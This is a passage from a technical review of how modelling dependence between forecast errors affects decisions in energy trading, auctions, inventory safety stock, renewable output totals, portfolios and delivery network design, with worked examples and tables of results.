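Dependence can also matter to a risk-neutral company that may switch off its farms, because switching off removes the whole profit, including $rI$. Suppose expected output is 10 megawatt-hours and both prices are expected to be 12 euros. If output and the intraday price are independent, the expected profit is 20 euros. If they instead have a correlation of −0.6, with standard deviations of 4 megawatt-hours and 10 euros, their covariance is −24 and the expected profit becomes an expected loss of 4 euros.

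Maciejowska and Nitka tested a rule that stops production when a chosen quantile of forecast profit is negative. In 2019–21, stopping in the riskiest 5% to 6% of hours raised profits to about 10% above those from selling the entire forecast a day ahead. This shows that a forecast of total profit is useful, but again it does not show how much of the gain comes from modelling dependence.

A company that cares about one combination of prices can also forecast that combination directly. For the gap between the day-ahead and intraday prices, 90% intervals from the joint scenarios contained 90.5% of outcomes in the first two years and 87.5% in the next two. Intervals from direct quantile forecasts of the gap contained 86.9% and 85.2%, but the direct forecasts had a better CRPS in both periods. The direct method accounts for dependence automatically, but the company needs a new model for each combination.

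*From electricity prices to profits* (2026) compares similar methods for battery trades in Germany and Spain. Quantile methods gave fairly well-calibrated forecasts for single hours but did not capture the dependence between hours. Scenarios that preserved the correlation between errors gave better forecasts of trading profits in both countries, including on average over all possible pairs of charging and discharging hours. This result is consistent with the German battery backtest on measured risk, but it does not show whether battery owners would have earned more.

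### Coordinated bidding by a hydropower producer

A hydropower producer can sell in several markets that clear one after another. In *sequential bidding*, the producer chooses its day-ahead bids using only day-ahead prices and considers later markets afterwards, while in *coordinated bidding* it also considers the later markets when choosing its day-ahead bids. *Portfolio size's effects on gains from coordinated bidding in electricity markets* (Kongelf, Overrein and colleagues, 2018) compares the two methods for a Norwegian producer over 250 days in 2016.

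The later markets pay for primary reserves, which respond automatically to small changes in grid frequency, and for balancing energy, which the grid operator uses to correct larger imbalances. The producer has up to three separate watercourses, each with one reservoir and one generator.

| Change from coordinated bidding | One watercourse | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total profit | +0.70% | +0.51% | +0.47% |
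| Day-ahead profit | −1.01% | −0.47% | −0.29% |
| Primary reserve profit | +53% | +37% | +30% |
| Profit from upward balancing | +18% | +11% | +8% |

Coordination changed the bids noticeably, moving sales towards the reserve markets, but barely changed total profit. A larger producer gains less from coordination because it can rearrange production among its generators when a good opportunity appears. But even a large producer can miss opportunities if it bids sequentially. When the day-ahead price alone is too low to justify running at night, it may have no generator running and so be unable to sell primary reserves.

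Coordination determines which markets a producer includes in its plan, while the dependence model determines which prices occur together in the scenarios. A producer could coordinate its bids using independent scenarios, or bid sequentially with a detailed model of dependence between hours. Kongelf and colleagues used copula-based scenarios for both strategies, so the gain of about half a percent they found from coordination is not an estimate of the value of modelling dependence.

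The comparison does limit one part of that value, because a producer that cannot model the dependence between markets can use sequential bidding instead and lose only 0.5% to 0.7% of its profit. It sets no such limit for dependence between hours of the day-ahead market, which both strategies included. With one watercourse, start-up costs came to 12% of the profit from sequential bidding, and the earlier simulation showed that strong dependence between periods can affect the bids of a plant with start-up costs.

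The shape of the dependence also mattered. When day-ahead prices were low, a further fall came with a sharp rise in the primary reserve price, but changes at higher day-ahead prices had little effect. A single correlation cannot describe this pattern, so Kongelf and colleagues used the ranks of past prices directly. Using prices instead of forecast errors may have overstated the dependence.

The total gain is small partly because the reserve markets are small. Kongelf and colleagues limit the producer to 15% of balancing demand, and consider an earlier estimate of gains of up to 25% too optimistic because it allowed unlimited sales. The survey *Hydropower bidding in a multi-market setting* (Aasgård, Fleten and colleagues, 2018) also describes the reported profit potential as limited.

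### Bidding in simultaneous auctions

Dependence can matter more when a buyer needs several goods together and must bid for all of them at once. In an example adapted from *Bidding under Uncertainty* (2012), a camera and a flash are worth $750 together and nothing separately. The camera costs $500 or $1,000 and the flash costs $50 or $300, with equal probability. The buyer can bid just enough to win each item at its low price.

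If the two prices are independent, the buyer wins both items a quarter of the time and often pays for one useless item. These bids lose an expected $87.50, and no other bids make a profit. If the prices are always low together or high together, the same bids earn an expected $100. A buyer who wrongly assumes independence would stay out of the auctions and miss this profit.

A common method forecasts the price of each good separately. *Self-Confirming Price Prediction for Bidding in Simultaneous Ascending Auctions* (2012) looks for marginal forecasts that are correct when all bidders use them as if prices were independent. Every marginal forecast can be correct even though the prices are dependent, so a bidder who checks one good at a time would never discover that the independence assumption is wrong. For sealed-bid auctions with independent private values, *Self-Confirming Price Prediction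 Strategies for Simultaneous One-Shot Auctions* (2012) shows that bidders can bid optimally using a price forecast, but in general it has to be a joint forecast.

Mayer, Sodomka and Greenwald (2013), in *The Price of Independence in Simultaneous Auctions*, measured the difference in simulations. Bidders compete for time slots in simultaneous auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In most settings, a bidder needs a random number of slots to complete a job, and getting fewer is worth nothing.

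Both methods start with a set of bids and revise them one slot at a time. The new bid for a slot is the expected value of winning it, given the current bids for the others. One method calculates this value from marginal price forecasts and the other from the joint forecast. Both used the same 10,000 price scenarios, so the marginals matched. The bids were evaluated on a second set of 10,000 scenarios. The table gives averages over 1,000 randomly drawn sets of values for the slots. The second column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the joint forecast and an independent one with the same marginals.

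| Setting | Strength of dependence | Expected gain, marginal forecasts | Expected gain, joint forecast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 slots, 2 bidders | 4.48 | 8.98 | 9.70 | +8.0% |
| 5 slots, 8 bidders | 1.38 | 4.02 | 4.01 | −0.2% |
| 10 slots, 5 bidders | 5.97 | 6.56 | 6.68 | +1.8% |
| 10 slots, 5 bidders who each need one slot | 0.66 | 6.02 | 6.01 | −0.2% |

(The printed table gives 8.0% for the third row too, but the gains in that row imply 1.8%, and the text says about 2%.)

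Modelling dependence changed both the bids and the profit in these auctions. The gain was largest with two bidders, where a single rival's needs determine the price of every slot. With eight bidders, different rivals can set the prices of different slots, so the dependence is weaker and the joint forecast brought no benefit. Some results were slightly negative, which can happen because the joint method doesn't always find the best set of bids, even when its forecast is correct.

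Strength of dependence alone poorly predicts the gain from the joint method across auctions of different sizes. Dependence was stronger with ten slots and five bidders than with five slots and two bidders, yet the gain was less than a quarter as large. The simulations favoured the joint method because they drew the test prices from the same distribution that it used as its forecast. A real bidder would have to estimate that distribution from past auctions, and errors in the estimate could remove part of an 8% gain or all of a 2% gain.

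## Results from stock control, portfolios and totals over time

In trading and auctions, the profit from modelling dependence was often small or hard to isolate. The effect is much clearer in stock control, where dependence between weekly errors directly affects how much safety stock a firm needs. In portfolios, however, using badly estimated correlations may do more harm than ignoring correlation altogether.

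### Safety stock over a delivery time

A shop that waits $L$ weeks for an order needs enough stock to cover its total forecast error over those weeks. As in the earlier example from Prak and colleagues, suppose that demand is independent from week to week, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the shop's forecast $\hat Y$ is the average of the last $M$ weeks, the total error splits into two parts:

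$$\sum_{k=1}^{L}(Y_k-\hat Y)=\sum_{k=1}^{L}(Y_k-\mu)+L(\mu-\hat Y).$$

The sum on the right is the random variation in future demand, and its variance is $L\sigma^2$. The last term is the shared error in the estimated mean, which adds $L^2\sigma^2/M$ to the variance. Treating the weekly errors as independent would add only $L\sigma^2/M$.

Suppose a shop wants a 95% chance of not running out of stock before an order arrives. Delivery takes four weeks, weekly demand has a standard deviation of 100 units, and mean demand is estimated from eight weeks of data.

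| Calculation | Standard deviation of the four-week error | Safety stock | Actual chance of not running out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the error in the mean | 200 | 329 | 91% |
| Includes it, but treats the weeks as independent | 212 | 349 | 92% |
| Includes it and the dependence | 245 | 403 | 95% |

The correlation between any two weekly errors is only 1/9, but ignoring it makes the safety stock 13% too low. The shop runs out in about 8% of order cycles instead of 5%, as Prak and colleagues also found in a simulation. If the shop has to estimate the standard deviation from the same eight weeks, the first two calculations prevent a stockout in only 89% and 90% of cycles. It should then also replace the normal multiplier of 1.645 with 1.895, from the Student-t distribution.

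The correct safety stock is $\sqrt{1+(L-1)/(M+1)}$ times the amount calculated by assuming independence. It is 41% larger with a six-week delivery time and four weeks of history, but only 3% larger with a four-week delivery time and a year of history. Assuming independence therefore does little harm in the second case, provided mean demand stays constant for the year. Firms often use shorter averages because mean demand changes within that time.

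When demand is correlated or drifts, a firm can avoid modelling each correlation by recording its total forecast error over each past delivery time and calculating the variance of those totals. *Approximations for the Lead Time Variance* compares this method with two simpler ones on simulated demand. The table shows how many percentage points each method's result was from a 95% target when the forecaster used the wrong type of demand model.

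| Method | Stable demand, 3 periods | Stable demand, 6 periods | Drifting demand, 3 periods | Drifting demand, 6 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step variance times the number of periods | −8.8 | −8.1 | −23.3 | −24.1 |
| Sum of the variances at each horizon | −8.1 | −7.2 | −21.8 | −21.9 |
| Variance of the total error | −1.1 | +0.6 | −7.9 | −6.4 |

The second method uses a separate variance for each horizon but assumes the errors are independent, so most of the difference between its results and those of the third method comes from dependence. On 111 daily sales series for dairy products and cheese from an American retailer, measuring total errors again came closest to the 95% target.

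Measuring total errors reduced lost sales, but only by increasing stock, and no method did better on both measures. With a target of 85%, it overshot by about 5 percentage points for stable demand over six periods. A firm that already adjusts its safety stock until it meets its target may therefore gain little. The method also needs a longer record than the simpler ones, which is a problem for new products.

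Fernández-Palacios, Ceballos and Muñoz-Ocaña (2026), in *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and non-normal forecast errors*, examined weekly forecast errors for 153 products at a consumer goods company. The errors had strong positive autocorrelation for 50.3% of the products, and among these the correlation between neighbouring weeks averaged 0.35. If that correlation shrank by the same proportion with each additional week between errors, these products would need 29% more safety stock over a four-week period than a formula that assumes independent errors gives.

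The researchers measured total errors over the four weeks that each production decision covers, using the forecasts available at the time of the decision. They also allowed for bias and skewness, and for larger errors when forecast sales were high. In a simulation of 2025, average inventory fell by 9.9% and the share of demand met from stock rose from 96.7% to 97.4%, still below the 98% target. The share of weeks without a stock-out fell from 96.1% to 95.3%.

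Modelling dependence probably did not cause the fall in inventory, since allowing for positive correlation raises safety stock if nothing else changes. Filtering out unusually influential past errors reduced inventory by 7.0% on its own. Fernández-Palacios and colleagues did not test the effect of dependence separately.

A planner who adds up the weekly 95% quantiles makes the opposite mistake, because the sum is correct only if the errors always rise and fall together. In the four-week example, this gives a safety stock of 698 units, which is 295 too many, whereas assuming independence gives 54 too few.

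The same mistake can cause even larger errors across regions. *Coherence is not enough* (2026) compares the sum of regional 95% quantiles with the 95% quantile of the national total for trips in Australia. The two typically differed by 160% of the width of the national forecast interval. With 16 independent, equally uncertain regions, normal errors and a 90% interval, the gap would be 150%.

### Totals and peaks of wind and solar power

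A grid operator may need to know how much wind or solar power a country will produce over three days, or how high output will peak. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Temporal Trajectories of Regional Power Production* (Thorarinsdottir, Løland and Lenkoski, 2019) forecasts the total and the peak for Germany over 72 hours, using weather forecasts and production data from 2011 and 2012.

The researchers compared three models. The joint model estimates the hourly forecasts and the correlation between their errors together. The other two treat the errors as independent, but one of them favours similar weather effects in neighbouring hours. The researchers then added to each model a Gaussian copula estimated from 100 days of past forecasts and outcomes. The table shows the CRPS in megawatts before and after adding the copula, with the best result for each quantity in bold.

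| Model | Wind total | Wind peak | Solar total | Solar peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model | 34,868 → 34,758 | 946 → **927** | 18,587 → 18,962 | 3,734 → 2,507 |
| Independent errors, similar weather response | 37,712 → **30,465** | 1,679 → 935 | 19,536 → 17,531 | 3,308 → 1,616 |
| Fully separate hours | 38,161 → 31,066 | 1,871 → 1,096 | 18,787 → **17,006** | 3,326 → **1,600** |

For wind, the model with independent errors and a similar weather response gave the best forecast of the total once it had a copula. The joint model with a copula was best for the peak, but only by 1%. For solar, modelling the hours fully separately and adding a copula gave the best forecasts of both the total and the peak. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues write that the copula improved every forecast of the solar total, but in their own figures it made the joint model's CRPS worse.

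Treating the hourly forecast errors as independent makes the range for the total too narrow and the forecast for the peak too high, because with 72 independent errors there are many chances for one hour to be extreme. Adding the copula to the winning solar model cut the CRPS by 9% for the total and by 52% for the peak. The forecast for each hour stayed the same, so the improvement came from modelling dependence.

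The copula did not improve the median forecast of the wind total. With independent errors and a similar weather response, the average error of that forecast was 43,010 megawatts without the copula and 43,390 with it. For the wind peak, the copula reduced the average error of the median forecast from 2,156 to 1,307. An operator therefore needs the copula for a central estimate of the peak, but not for one of total output.

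The joint model did poorly on totals partly because its hourly forecasts were worse. Its CRPS for the first day of wind output was 676, compared with 564 for the other two models. Estimating the copula separately lets the forecaster choose the best hourly model first, then correct the dependence using that model's errors.

### Equal weighting against optimised portfolios

An investor who wants the least risky portfolio needs the variances and covariances of all the assets. When assets are similar, small errors in these inputs can greatly change the portfolio weights the optimiser produces. For example, two assets might each have a true standard deviation of 20%, with a correlation of 0.95. The investor estimates the correlation correctly but puts the second asset's standard deviation at 22%.

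| Method | Weight on each asset | Risk the investor expects | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise risk using the estimates | 137.5% and −37.5% | 19.83% | 20.51% |
| Minimise risk, assuming zero correlation | 54.8% and 45.2% | 14.80% | 19.75% |
| Equal weights | 50% and 50% | 20.74% | 19.75% |

Using the correct correlation makes the portfolio riskier in this case, because the investor sells one asset short to exploit a difference that doesn't exist. Assuming zero correlation gives a portfolio close to the best one but badly understates its risk. The assumption is therefore good enough here for choosing the weights, but not for deciding how much money to put at risk.

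*Exploiting Common Volatility Dynamics in High-Dimensional Portfolio Selection* (2026) reports the same behaviour in real portfolios. The minimum-variance strategy took large offsetting positions in similar assets, which can require a lot of borrowing.

Equal weighting requires no estimation. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared it with 14 optimisation models on seven datasets. No model was consistently better on the Sharpe ratio (average return above the risk-free rate, divided by its standard deviation), return adjusted for risk aversion, or the amount of trading required. Using parameters based on the US stock market, they calculated that the standard mean-variance strategy and its extensions would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal weighting with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

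Covariances are only part of the reason, because a mean-variance investor must also estimate average returns, which is harder. If an asset's monthly return has a standard deviation of 5%, ten years of data still leave a standard error of 0.46 percentage points on the monthly average, or 5.5 points a year. The 2009 results therefore provide little evidence about an investor who only wants to reduce risk.

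Later researchers responded with methods that rely less on noisy estimates. DeMiguel, Garlappi, Nogales and Uppal (2009) limited the size of the positions in minimum-variance portfolios, which works much like shrinkage. Tu and Zhou (2011) combined optimised portfolios with equal weighting. Among other rules, Kirby and Ostdiek (2012) proposed one that sets each asset's weight from its variance and ignores correlations. A rule can beat equal weighting on a few datasets by chance, so Bowei Li uses many more datasets to test 13 rules that supposedly beat it.

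The more recent evidence is mixed. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, replicated the 2009 study and reached the conclusion in their title. *Shrinkage Estimators for Mean and Covariance* (2026) tests shrinkage in mean-variance and minimum-variance portfolios and finds that a covariance estimator with two shrinkage parameters did better than the models it was compared with.

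Modelling how covariances change over time can also reduce risk. In *Exploiting Common Volatility Dynamics in High-Dimensional Portfolio Selection*, models that pooled information across assets gave the lowest portfolio standard deviation over 8,841 days. But portfolios based on changing covariances required more trading than one based on a constant, shrunken covariance matrix, so trading costs would offset some of the benefit.

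*When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) shows that equal weighting minimises variance exactly when every row of the assets' covariance matrix has the same sum, or equivalently, when the vector of ones is an eigenvector of the matrix. This holds, for example, if all assets have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation, whether 0 or 0.9, so the assets don't have to be independent. Equal weighting works well for similar assets, but is a poor way to minimise risk if some are much more volatile than others.

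### Copulas and value at risk

Once an investor has chosen the weights, the dependence still determines how much the portfolio could lose. *The Dependence Structure between Carbon Emission Allowances and Financial Markets* (Gronwald, Ketterer and Trück, 2011) studied portfolios that combine European carbon allowances with commodities or shares. Some earlier studies had found zero or negative correlation between allowances and other investments, which would make allowances useful for spreading risk.

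Gronwald and colleagues instead found significant dependence, which was stronger during the financial crisis. An investor who ignored it would underestimate the risk.

The study then compared several copulas with simpler methods, including one based only on variances and covariances. The Student-t copula measured value at risk adequately at different confidence levels, while other models did not. This agrees with the theory that tail dependence matters for extreme losses. However, the comparison with the variance-covariance method does not isolate the effect of the copula, because that method also assumes normal marginals.

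One year of data is again too short for such a test. Losses should exceed a correct 99% value at risk on an average of 2.5 days in a year of 250 trading days, but in about one year in nine they will exceed it on five or more days.

### Planning a delivery network

Dependence can change the structure of a plan as well as its safety margin. In service network design, a carrier chooses its routes and vehicle capacity before it knows demand. *Correlations in stochastic programming* (Lium, Crainic and Wallace, 2007) shows that the best network can depend heavily on the correlations between demands.

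For example, suppose a carrier serves two towns, each of which needs either 5 or 15 loads a day with equal probability. Capacity booked in advance costs 1 per load, and each load beyond that capacity costs 3. The carrier can book separate vehicles with room for 15 loads per town, or a shared vehicle with room for 20 loads, which costs an extra 2 because its route is longer.

| Demand in the two towns | Expected cost, separate vehicles | Expected cost, shared vehicle |
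|---|---|---|
| Always opposite | 30 | 22 |
| Independent | 30 | 29.5 |
| Always the same | 30 | 37 |

A carrier that assumes demand in the two towns is independent chooses the shared vehicle. If demand actually rises and falls together, the shared vehicle costs 23% more than separate vehicles would. Sharing is valuable when low demand in one town frees capacity for the other, which happens less often when demand is positively correlated.

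Lium and colleagues also use a constructed example, so their study explains how correlation can change a network but does not measure how often this happens for real carriers. A carrier can check its own case with a matched-marginal comparison. If the network has the same routes and capacities with and without dependence, the carrier can plan with separate demand forecasts.
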